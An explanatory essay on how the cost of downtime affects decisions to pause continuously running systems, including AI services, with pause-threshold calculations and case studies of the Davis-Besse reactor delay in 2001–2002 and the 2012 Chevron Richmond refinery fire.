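# How the cost of downtime affects decisions to pause continuously running AI

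## Why it is costly to stop a system that runs around the clock

Continuous operation means running a system day and night, stopping only for maintenance. Nuclear reactors, oil refineries, payment networks, electricity grids and cloud data centres all run this way. So do many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in which a company runs a trained model at all hours to produce answers or actions for users, a stage engineers call inference. Downtime is time when such a system is not providing its service. Operators commonly set an uptime target, the share of time the service should be available. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

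Much downtime is accidental, but a pause is a deliberate, reversible stop of all or part of a running system for safety reasons. Decision-makers can make a false stop, in response to a warning that turns out to be wrong, or a missed stop, in which they fail to stop the system despite a real danger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, finds both errors in the use of escalator stop buttons. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had worried about false stops, and at first it did not advertise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

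Stopping a refinery or a large AI service can cost millions of dollars, so an operator who receives an uncertain warning has a reason to keep it running.

### What a stop costs

The most obvious cost is lost output. A refinery can sell from its tanks for a while, but an electricity supplier or chatbot operator has little or no stock to sell. The operator may also owe refunds or penalties if its contracts promise a level of availability. Some customers leave for a competitor and do not return, a loss that may outlast the stop by years.

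Restarting also requires inspections, tests, refilling, reheating, and often a restart approval, which is the decision to let a stopped system run again and the evidence required for that decision. In heavy industry, restarting is also dangerous. The *Safety Digest* of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process accidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal running. That estimate goes back to a 1992 list of large property losses, so the exact multiple is dated, but later accidents fit the pattern. In 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia as workers restarted a unit after a long outage, killing two people. The company had not tested and calibrated the equipment first, and had not trained the operators enough on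 a new control system. CSB (2005) reported that three of the 38 major accidents it had investigated between 1998 and 2005 happened during the start-up of continuous equipment, and that those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists some of the reasons why restarting a continuous plant is risky. Crews have little practice because startups are rare, much of the work is manual, and operators may be tired after long hours during the shutdown. Managers may also be in a hurry to resume production. The cost of downtime can therefore do harm both by discouraging a stop and by rushing the restart.

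A plant can remain dangerous after its machinery stops. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column that had been idle for five weeks exploded because steam leaking through valves had kept heating the material left inside. Stopping suddenly can also cause an accident in a plant that holds hot, pressurised or reacting material. Perez describes how the law therefore requires trained operators to shut down such a plant in a set order.

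Finally, a stop can hurt the people who rely on the service. In September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. That stop was accidental, but it shows how much people can depend on a single kind of facility. In software, two arrangements reduce this harm. A fallback is a safer, usually weaker, substitute that takes over when the main system stops. A rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one while the service continues. Where neither exists, reluctance to stop may reflect real concern for users.

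### The pause threshold

These costs can go into a simple calculation. Suppose an operator is warned of a danger and judges that it is real with probability p. Let L be the total loss if the danger is real and the system keeps running, and let r be the share of that loss that pausing avoids, which is well below 1 if the pause comes late or reaches only part of the system. Let s be the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears, and C the cost of pausing.

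Running on costs the decider p × s × L on average. Pausing costs C plus whatever part of the loss the pause fails to prevent, which on average is p × s × (1 − r) × L. Pausing is cheaper when the difference between the two loss terms, p × r × s × L, is larger than C. Rearranged, the rule is to stop when

p > C / (r × s × L)

The right-hand side is the pause threshold: the probability of real danger above which stopping costs less, in expectation, than carrying on. For a possible loss of $1 billion, half of which a pause would avoid, it takes these values:

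| Cost of pausing | Decider bears the whole loss (s = 1) | Decider bears a tenth (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| $10 million | 2% | 20% |

The risk of an accident must be higher to justify a pause when stopping is expensive, or when other people would bear much of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on others an external cost. Suppose a $20 million pause would avert a 3% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected loss is $30 million, so an operator liable for all of it would be better off pausing. An operator liable for only a tenth would expect to lose $3 million, and would be better off keeping the system running.

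Pausing also costs people other than the operator. Suppose a pause costs the operator $2 million and its customers $8 million, and an accident would cost $500 million. Counting everyone's losses, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 2%. An operator who bears a tenth of the accident loss waits until the chance reaches 4%. If it bore the whole accident loss but none of its customers' losses from the pause, it would stop at 0.4%, which is too soon. Making the operator fully liable for accidents therefore does not guarantee good decisions if nobody counts the losses that unnecessary pauses cause users.

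The formula extends a rule that meteorologists have long used to decide when a weather warning justifies protective action. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on forecasting, traces the rule to Anders Ångström in 1922. Under the basic rule, a user takes precautions whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

In later work on the rule, *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) describes a warning system by its hit rate, the chance of a warning when the danger is real, and its false alarm rate, the chance of a warning when it is not. His condition for a warning system to be better than never acting can be applied to the example above. If the danger is real on one occasion in a thousand and the threshold is 0.4%, the hit rate must be at least four times the false alarm rate. At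 a threshold of 4%, it must be about 42 times as high. Acting on the same alarm may therefore be well worthwhile for society but not for the company that receives it.

An operator might reasonably choose to stop the system at a probability above or below the threshold. An organisation that could not survive one very large loss has reason to accept more false stops, because minimising its average loss may not protect it from ruin. In Stephenson's example, a warning system tuned for the lowest average loss sounds a false alarm on 8% of the safe days, and one tuned to limit unusually large losses does so on 23%. But repeated false alarms make people ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when users have little tolerance for false alarms, warnings can be more valuable if the forecaster issues them only at a probability above the basic ratio.

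### The "one more day" error

The threshold leads to bad decisions if the operator compares a pause with only one more day of running. Suppose a fault has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $1 billion loss, and a single $2 million pause would repair it completely. One day's expected loss is $1 million, half the cost of the pause, so an operator who makes the comparison each morning will choose to run every day. After 100 days, the chance that the loss has occurred is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, so the operator has accepted an expected loss of roughly $95 million to save $2 million.

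Comparing the whole cost of the pause with a single day of danger is a mistake, because the repair would also remove the danger on every later day. If the repair has to happen at some point, the choice is between pausing today and pausing tomorrow. Waiting a day adds $1 million of expected loss and saves only a day's interest on the $2 million cost of the pause, about $270 at 5% a year.

Waiting can still make sense when a cheaper stop is near. If the plant is due to close for maintenance tomorrow, and the repair would add no cost then, accepting one more day of risk is cheaper than a special pause. If the closure is three days away, waiting is no longer cheaper. Operators sometimes ask for much longer delays. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, for example, obtained a seven-week extension.

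The economist George Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, modelled how people fall into such sequences of repeated decisions, in which each error does little harm but the total can be large. The burden of acting today feels more vivid than the burden of acting tomorrow, so people put the task off, sincerely but wrongly believing they will do it the next day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, asked how an employer should deal with this when some days really are worse than others for doing the job. Their answer typically involves a penalty that grows with delay, which lets people wait for a convenient moment but discourages them from waiting indefinitely.

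### Why running systems keep running and stopped ones stay stopped

Restart costs can also make it worthwhile to keep running at a loss, as the economist Avinash Dixit showed in a 1989 paper on entry and exit under uncertainty. In his model, a firm pays a fixed sum to start production and may pay another to stop, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm should wait to start until the price is above the textbook threshold, which is running costs plus interest on the start-up cost. Once running, it should keep producing even when the price falls somewhat below running costs, the textbook point for stopping. If it stops and the price then recovers, it must pay the start-up cost again, so staying in production has a value beyond current profit.

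The gap between the price at which a firm starts and the price at which it stops can be wide. For example, a firm might pay $1 a year per unit of capacity to run, $4 to start and nothing to stop, with an interest rate of 2.5% and a price that has no trend but typically moves by about 10% a year. The textbook triggers are $1.10 to start and $1.00 to stop, while Dixit's equations give about $1.47 and $0.77. At any price between Dixit's two triggers, a running firm keeps running and an idle firm stays idle, even though both face the same conditions. Economists call this dependence on past states hysteresis.

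Real firms behave somewhat like this. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, noted that companies often stay in business through long periods of operating losses. Moel and Tufano, in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and found strong evidence of hysteresis in owners' decisions to open and close them. The published version of 2002 adds that closures also depended on firm-specific managerial factors, which a strict version of the model leaves out.

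The effect does not always run in the same direction either. Weeds (1999) showed in *'Reverse Hysteresis'* that a firm running a research project with unpredictable results may do best to abandon it quickly, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A pause also differs from an exit because the firm keeps the means to restart. In *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018) studied firms that can either pause in this way, called mothballing, or close for good. They found cases in which a firm near the point of closing might mothball after conditions improved and close for good after they worsened.

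Dixit's analysis can be applied to safety decisions by replacing the price with the estimated danger. When restarting is expensive, an operator can be right to keep a plant running on the same evidence that would justify keeping an idle plant shut. The analogy is limited because Dixit's firm risks only some further operating losses while it waits for news, whereas an operator who waits near a hazard may suffer an accident. Waiting is much easier to justify when an inspection result is due in an hour than when nobody is investigating.

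### Two meanings of erosion

The reluctance to stop a system that people attribute to production pressure can reflect a real increase in the harm that stopping causes. If hospitals come to depend on an AI service and have no fallback, a pause does more harm than it once did, and the operator is right to require a higher probability of danger before imposing one. The remedy is to reduce the harm of a pause, for instance by building a fallback.

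Erosion can also occur while every cost stays the same. The burden of proof can change, which is the rule on whether people must show danger to stop the system or show safety to keep it running. If managers at the operator with the 0.4% threshold insist on evidence that an accident is more likely than not, they raise that threshold 125-fold, and no figure for the cost of downtime justifies the increase. Stop authority, the recognised power of a person or body to halt a system, can also become unclear, so that each person who sees the danger assumes the decision belongs to someone else.

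The 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the standard example of a reversed burden of proof. Engineers had argued against launching in freezing weather because the seals in the booster rockets might fail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that managers once had to establish that a flight was safe, but after repeated schedule slips, those urging caution had to prove it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Following the sociologist Diane Vaughan, the paper stresses that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, since each earlier flight with damaged seals had ended well. If that is right, much erosion never appears as a decision to accept more risk, because the threshold stays the same while the estimate of p falls below it.

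Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted in the same way at the leading AI companies. They acknowledge that their three historical cases cannot show how often such a shift ends in disaster. Their evidence from inside the AI companies is also much thinner than the record on *Challenger*.

Perez observes that the developer of an AI agent, the business that deploys it and the owner of the computers it runs on can each stop only part of the system. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly the technical means for vehicles and robots. A stop would not have been worth its cost in every case, so the 80% is not a rate of unjustified refusals.

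People with clear authority to stop don't always do so, even when they would lose little by stopping. Pilots must abandon a landing and circle round if their approach to the runway is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organisation can lose its safety margin without anyone choosing to give it up. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may follow. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures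 push practice towards the limit of acceptable performance, and over time it is likely to drift there.

When a plant has several independent safeguards, weakening one has no visible effect, so under cost pressure they tend to decay together. Rasmussen saw the same pattern in the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people handling cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and berths had each economised within their own area, and none could see the combined result. He concluded that if the final slip had not caused such an accident, something else probably would have later.

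He was doubtful about two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and a campaign works only while someone keeps it going. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible to the people working near it. A pre-set trigger does this for a decision to pause by fixing in advance a condition that requires a stop. With an automatic trip, equipment or software carries out the stop without a human decision.

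It is hard to know where the boundary lies. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated the account on a computer and reproduced the drift, which shows that the idea is coherent but not that organisations in general behave this way. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) objects that the original diagram specifies neither units of movement nor measurable boundaries. He tried to supply both for software that automatically repeats failed requests, which rescues individual requests but adds to the load. In each of two test runs, repeats made up 16.67% of all attempts, against a limit of 50%. The runs would have looked equally safe from that figure alone, but the share was falling in one and rising towards the limit in the other. The limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing them leads to service failure.

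## The delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor, 2001–2002

Nuclear operating licences make some safety boundaries explicit, as Rasmussen recommended. The licence for Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, required the plant to shut down if any cooling water leaked through the walls of the vessel and pipes that contain it. By November 2001, officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought it highly probable that the plant was leaking, but they let its owner, FirstEnergy, keep it running until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Only a thin inner lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the water in.

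### Cracks at similar reactors

Water under high pressure cools the fuel at Davis-Besse. Sixty-nine vertical tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and guide the rods that control the nuclear reaction. A crack along a nozzle's length may cause a leak, but a crack around its circumference is more dangerous because it can grow until the nozzle breaks and the pressure ejects it. Water would then escape through the hole, and if the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel would probably melt.

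In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running almost halfway around two nozzles. That August the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Crews can do this inspection only when the reactor is shut down. By mid-November, the operators of ten of these twelve reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so in time. The exceptions were Davis-Besse and a reactor at the D.C. Cook plant. The NRC gave the Cook reactor 19 extra days because it had already stood idle for about a month that autumn.

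FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when the plant was due to stop for refuelling. The NRC's Inspector General (2002) recorded the company's reasons in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. An early inspection would mean paying for two shutdowns within a few months. Specialised crews and equipment were hard to book, and one NRC engineer thought the country had only two sets of the equipment. The company also warned that a stop might strain winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio, and that inspectors would receive more radiation than if they did the work during refuelling. Its case therefore included effects on customers and workers as well as its own expenses.

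NRC officials were unconvinced and drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. In *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, Samuel Collins, who directed the NRC's reactor office, noted that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and that three had the more dangerous circumferential cracks. FirstEnergy had never examined all 69 nozzles at Davis-Besse. Its cameras had covered 65 in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, as deposits of boric acid hid more and more of them. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the reaction, so the deposits were a sign that water was escaping somewhere. FirstEnergy blamed leaks from other equipment above the lid.

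The draft order reached the agency's five commissioners on 21 November. About six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, do less maintenance on backup safety systems while the plant was running, and dedicate an operator to starting the emergency cooling. FirstEnergy could not get new fuel before 16 February, so it would still need only one shutdown under this offer.

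These measures may have added little safety. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that one NRC official considered them "window dressing". Lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff valued the dedicated operator, but learned after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

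On 28 November a dozen or more NRC staff met to discuss the offer. Brian Sheron, the manager who had called the meeting, first asked them to choose between accepting it and issuing the order. Three people voted for the order. He then asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to break loose, or another serious event to occur, before 16 February. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order. The two questions are different, since someone could think an accident unlikely within seven weeks and still think the risk too high to accept. The second question put the burden on the three dissenters to say that the plant was unsafe. They later told Collins that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection.

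### The risk estimate

The NRC staff had estimated the risk by multiplying two numbers. The first was the yearly frequency of a nozzle failure that would let coolant escape, which they put at 2×10⁻², or 1 in 50. The second was the probability that such an accident would go on to damage the reactor core, which FirstEnergy had put at 2.7×10⁻³, or about 1 in 370:

2×10⁻² per year × 2.7×10⁻³ = 5.4×10⁻⁵ per year

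The result is about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC put the added probability of core damage from the seven extra weeks of running at about 5×10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. Prorating the annual rate gives about 7×10⁻⁶. The NRC's figure is lower because the agency treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year and rounded down.

Even the lower figure was above the agency's guidelines. The NRC would generally refuse any change to a plant's licence that raised the frequency of core damage by 1×10⁻⁵ per year or more. A separate guide, for requests to relax a plant's operating rules, suggests that an added probability of core damage above 5×10⁻⁷ is unacceptable.

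| Added risk of core damage | Estimate | Guideline limit | Estimate divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | 5.4×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁵ | 5.4 |
| Over seven weeks, as the NRC stated it | 5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Over seven weeks, by simple proration | 7×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 14 |

The plant's normal risk of core damage from all causes was between 4×10⁻⁵ and 6.6×10⁻⁵ per year, and the cracked nozzles roughly doubled it.

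NRC officials replied that the extra risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. In 2004 they added that the yearly limit applies to an annual average. If the extra risk lasts for 13% of a year and is zero for the rest, the average falls below 1×10⁻⁵. Three nuclear engineers who advised GAO called this reading "at best unusual". Averaging also does not bring the estimate within the second limit, which applies to a probability over a period. The estimate exceeded that limit at least tenfold.

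The first number in the multiplication, the yearly frequency of a nozzle accident, was especially weak. FirstEnergy had estimated it at 2.58×10⁻³, which would have kept the yearly risk under the limit. NRC staff gave the company less credit for its past inspections and arrived at 3.4×10⁻². One of them then cut this to 2×10⁻² to make it a best estimate rather than a more cautious one. The engineers interviewed about a dozen people involved in the case and heard several accounts of where the number had come from. FirstEnergy had also left the four nozzles at the centre of the lid out of its calculation because it considered them not susceptible to circumferential cracking. The inspection later found cracks through the walls of three central nozzles, one of which also had a circumferential crack.

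The NRC had not calculated the uncertainty in the final figure. GAO's advisers thought the margin of error would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, has published extracts from a staff briefing of 30 November 2001. The extracts give a range for the added frequency of core damage of 1.1×10⁻⁶ to 1.3×10⁻⁴ per year, from well below the yearly limit to 13 times that limit.

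A calculation of costs and benefits would probably have favoured the delay, though, unless the people doing it had reason to think the risk estimate far too low. Replacement electricity for Davis-Besse had cost about $550,000 a day during its refuelling in 2000, so 47 days would cost roughly $26 million. An accident would have to cost almost $4 trillion to justify spending that much, which is what a pause threshold as low as 7×10⁻⁶ implies. The NRC's limits are much stricter than such a calculation would support because it must ensure adequate protection of the public before it may consider costs.

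### What the estimate left out

They did have reason, because the estimate covered only circumferential cracks that might break a nozzle. It left out cracks along the length of the nozzles, which were probably the main source of the leak, and the damage the leaking water could do to the steel around them.

NRC staff knew that boric acid can corrode steel, but they wrongly assumed that water escaping at about 600°F would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder. The white deposits around the plant seemed to confirm this. GAO's advisers explained that as water evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated and corrosive, and the liquid evaporates more slowly. Wet acid can therefore reach the metal under a crust of dry powder. In laboratory tests, boric acid dripping onto hot carbon steel had corroded it at around four inches a year.

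Some of this evidence had been available since 1998, when the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, published corrosion tests. An NRC official said the agency had not considered the tests when it made its decision because the institute had never formally submitted its report. The institute pointed out that the NRC charges a fee for submissions. French regulators had taken cracked nozzles seriously and required frequent inspections, which led plant owners to replace their reactor lids.

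There were also signs at Davis-Besse itself. Before 1998 the coolers that circulate air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff had to clean boric acid off them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002, and some of the dust in them was rust. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine task. In 2000 it restarted the reactor before workers had removed all the acid from the lid, because the restart schedule limited how much work they could do. For more than a decade, mainly because of cost, it had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

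This looks much like the drift that Rasmussen described. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about most of the signs but did not recognise what they meant, and the agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout. NRC investigators later concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The people deciding on the seven-week delay were therefore relying on an estimate of the danger that was already much too low.

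It is still uncertain how close the lining came to bursting. In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months. Two tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory left GAO's advisers less reassured. A replica of the damaged lid burst at 2,000 pounds per square inch in one test and 2,700 in the other, and Davis-Besse had been running at 2,185. The advisers thought a proper analysis would have clearly supported a prompt shutdown.

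### A leak that only a shutdown could prove

The NRC can order a plant to close if it is clearly breaking an important safety rule and endangering the public. A leak through the reactor vessel wall would have met that standard. NRC officials knew of cracks at other plants, and a FirstEnergy manager had admitted that Davis-Besse was probably leaking too, but they decided this evidence was not enough without direct proof. GAO described the result as a Catch-22, in which the agency needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it.

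Instruments could not show whether a nozzle was leaking while the plant was running. The licence allowed leaks of up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, because valves and seals also lose water. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute.

The problem does not arise if a regulator is allowed to act on a high probability of danger, or if the operator has to show that there is no leak. Drafters of AI bills face a similar choice between standards of proof. At Davis-Besse, the bulletin had asked operators to justify any delay, so FirstEnergy formally had the burden of proof.

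The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the agency's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected this conclusion on behalf of all five commissioners. He explained that officials would have needed to establish that there was a leak only if they had shut the plant for breaking its licence. The draft order relied on a different argument, that the NRC lacked reasonable assurance of public safety without an inspection.

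The text of the order supports him. Collins argued that the inspections required by existing rules could not detect this kind of cracking, so a plant could obey the rules and still be unsafe. He also judged that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles the NRC uses to weigh such risks. The agency could therefore have legally ordered a shutdown without proving a leak. It is less clear whether its officials were prepared to do so. According to the Inspector General, Collins said he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered Collins raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a later date.

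The choice of deadline made the order harder to defend. Officials had picked 31 December to give operators about five months to arrange an inspection, and had no technical reason to prefer it to a nearby date. Aides to the commissioners asked why running the plant on 5 January would be worse than on 31 December, and the staff had no good answer. This reasoning can lead to the "one more day" error, because almost any deadline looks arbitrary when the alternative is a few more days. GAO's advisers thought that FirstEnergy's challenge to the date had in practice moved the burden of proof from the company to the NRC, much as it had moved to the engineers before the *Challenger* launch. They suggested that a deadline based on a risk calculation would have been easier to enforce.

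In 28 years, the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

### Whether cost drove the decision

NRC officials openly considered what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. One of the agency's performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", meaning requirements beyond those needed for safety. Deregulation of the electricity industry had also shifted some of the cost of a forced shutdown from customers to shareholders. Collins told the Inspector General that it was right to consider the business case as long as safety came first. Another senior manager wrote in an email that "it would clearly be punitive" to close a plant immediately and keep it closed for a month until inspection equipment was available.

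The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* attributed the delay "in large part" to a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an earlier shutdown.

Meserve called this finding incorrect. He wrote that the NRC had let the plant keep running only after its experts agreed unanimously that this raised no significant safety concern. He also argued that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks. It found 24 cracks in five nozzles, and the only circumferential one was 1.18 inches long and did not go through the wall. The cavity had surprised everyone, and Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by something the staff had not known.

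His defence is fair on the cracks but does not cover the whole decision. The unanimous answer at the 28 November meeting was to the second question, after three people had voted for the order. The risk estimate also left out corrosion, so a correct forecast of crack sizes cannot show that the estimate was sound. NIRS draws the opposite conclusion from the same inspection, which confirmed the staff's earlier warning that the plant was leaking in breach of its licence.

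GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the Inspector General's finding about motive. The NRC kept no minutes of the decisive meetings and did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until December 2002, a year late, which a manager called an "oversight". GAO did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what officials knew at the time, but it concluded that the way they reached it lacked credibility.

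The date the staff accepted is some evidence that cost mattered, because 16 February was the first day on which FirstEnergy could refuel and nothing in the risk figures favored it. The staff may still have sincerely believed that the plant was safe until then. They could have looked for a later date to spare the company money, and accepted it in good conscience because they believed the nozzles would hold.

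### Two years out of service

Once the cavity was found, FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval. This time the burden of proof was on the company. It had to replace the damaged lid, correct the programmes that had failed to catch the corrosion, and show that it was ready to run the plant safely. It also replaced the plant's management. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still thought that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that FirstEnergy commission annual independent reviews of the plant's safety culture for five years.

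The shutdown lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement electricity and $47 million for the new lid. An ordinary refuelling stop cost about $60 million. Little of the difference was due to the seven-week delay, because the acid had been corroding the lid for years and the lid would have needed replacing even if the reactor had shut down in December. The company would have saved far more by looking for the source of the acid in 1999 or 2000 than by shutting down in December.

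The NRC could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day, less than a quarter of what a day's replacement power had cost in 2000. The threat of a fine for a single violation was therefore a much weaker reason to shut down than the cost of replacement power was to keep running. In May 2004, NRC investigators and the Department of Justice were still examining what FirstEnergy had known about the reactor's condition and whether it had given the NRC complete and accurate information.

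After the discovery, the NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, but it did not change how it decides whether to shut down a plant. GAO recommended specific guidance for such decisions, covering which factors officials should consider, how much weight to give each and how good the evidence must be. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers could judge the rest. It also rejected its own task force's proposal to review how the industry considers economic factors when deciding on inspections and repairs.

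## The refinery leak at Richmond, California, in 2012

Staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had less than three hours to decide whether to shut down a leaking unit, whereas the decision about Davis-Besse took months. On the afternoon of 6 August 2012 an operator found hot oil dripping from a pipe, and the unit kept running while managers, inspectors and firefighters tried to find the cause. The pipe burst at about 6:30 pm. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. In the following weeks about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. According to the CSB's final report on the accident, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), staff had enough time to shut the unit down.

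### From a drip to a fire

The leak was in the refinery's crude unit, which heats crude oil and separates it in a tall column, the first step in refining. An 8-inch pipe carried one of the products, a diesel-like oil, away from the column at about 640°F. At about 3:50 pm the operator found a puddle 18 inches across beneath this pipe and saw there was no way to isolate the pipe from the column, so staff would have to shut down the whole unit to stop the flow.

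The operator's supervisor and the shift leader saw about 40 drips a minute. They thought the leak was serious but too small to require a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, which taped off an area 20 feet square. About 40 people came to the scene. The inspectors among them knew that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but measurements as recent as June suggested that it would last until the next planned shutdown in 2016. The group therefore suspected a local fault that a clamp might fix, such as wear from rubbing against a support.

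Insulation hid the hole, so the group decided to strip it off before choosing between a clamp and a shutdown. Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole, but gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built scaffolding under the leak, and two firefighters climbed up to cut away the metal covering. They carried on after white vapour began to come out. Then the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the flames and knocked off more insulation with jets of water. Oil was then spraying from the pipe, and managers finally decided to shut the unit down, which would take hours.

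The vapour cloud ignited about two minutes after it engulfed the crew. Eighteen of the 19 employees had just got clear. The other, a firefighter in an engine 65 feet from the leak and well outside the taped area, escaped through the flames in his protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. The county told people in Richmond and two neighbouring communities to stay indoors for about four and a half hours, though some of its warning calls went out more than four hours after the release. Hospitals admitted about 20 of the residents who sought treatment. In January 2013, California's workplace safety regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million (ICIS, *Agency calls for stricter rules after US Chevron refinery fire*, 2013).

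The inspection at Richmond added to the danger, though waiting for an inspection result can be justified in other cases. Tests on the failed pipe suggest the hooked pole may have punctured it. The inspection was also unlikely to change the decision, because the pipe was probably too thin to support a clamp, and designing one for this kind of leak can take several days. CSB investigators thought a proper review of the options would have led to an immediate shutdown whichever repair the group considered.

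Investigators judged that if someone had given the order soon after the leak was found, staff would have had time to complete an emergency shutdown, or at least to empty the pipe of liquid. That judgment relies partly on hindsight, since the people at the scene believed the pipe had four years of life left. But some of the information they needed was available. Some firefighters thought the oil was at about 130°F, when it was near the temperature at which it ignites without a spark. The written safety plan for the job listed the pressure in the pipe as a hazard but did not mention the temperature.

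### Why nobody used stop-work authority

Chevron gave every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt work that seems unsafe, but nobody formally used it that day. Some people at the scene told CSB investigators that they had been uneasy about removing the insulation, and some had recommended shutting the unit down, but they left the decision to the managers present.

One worker said they thought the unit should stop, then walked away "because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested that the leak might be higher up the pipe and that it would be safer to shut the line down. Managers replied that this was an emergency and the job had to go ahead at once. Everyone else seemed to agree, so the second worker dropped the matter, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." But some of the people who seemed to agree had doubts too.

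Richmond workers had successfully used their authority to stop work in simpler cases, such as when someone skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. Stops like these cost little, and the danger is easy to point out. Stopping the crude unit would have interrupted the first stage of refining on uncertain evidence, in front of senior staff who wanted to continue.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had seen this problem before, when a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in nearby Martinez in 1999. Managers argued that the workers should have stopped the job. Investigators replied that stop-work authority is a weak safeguard because workers have to use it when the pressure to finish is greatest, and often against a supervisor's instructions. By then contractors and equipment may be standing idle at the company's expense. Careful planning before the job starts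 is more reliable.

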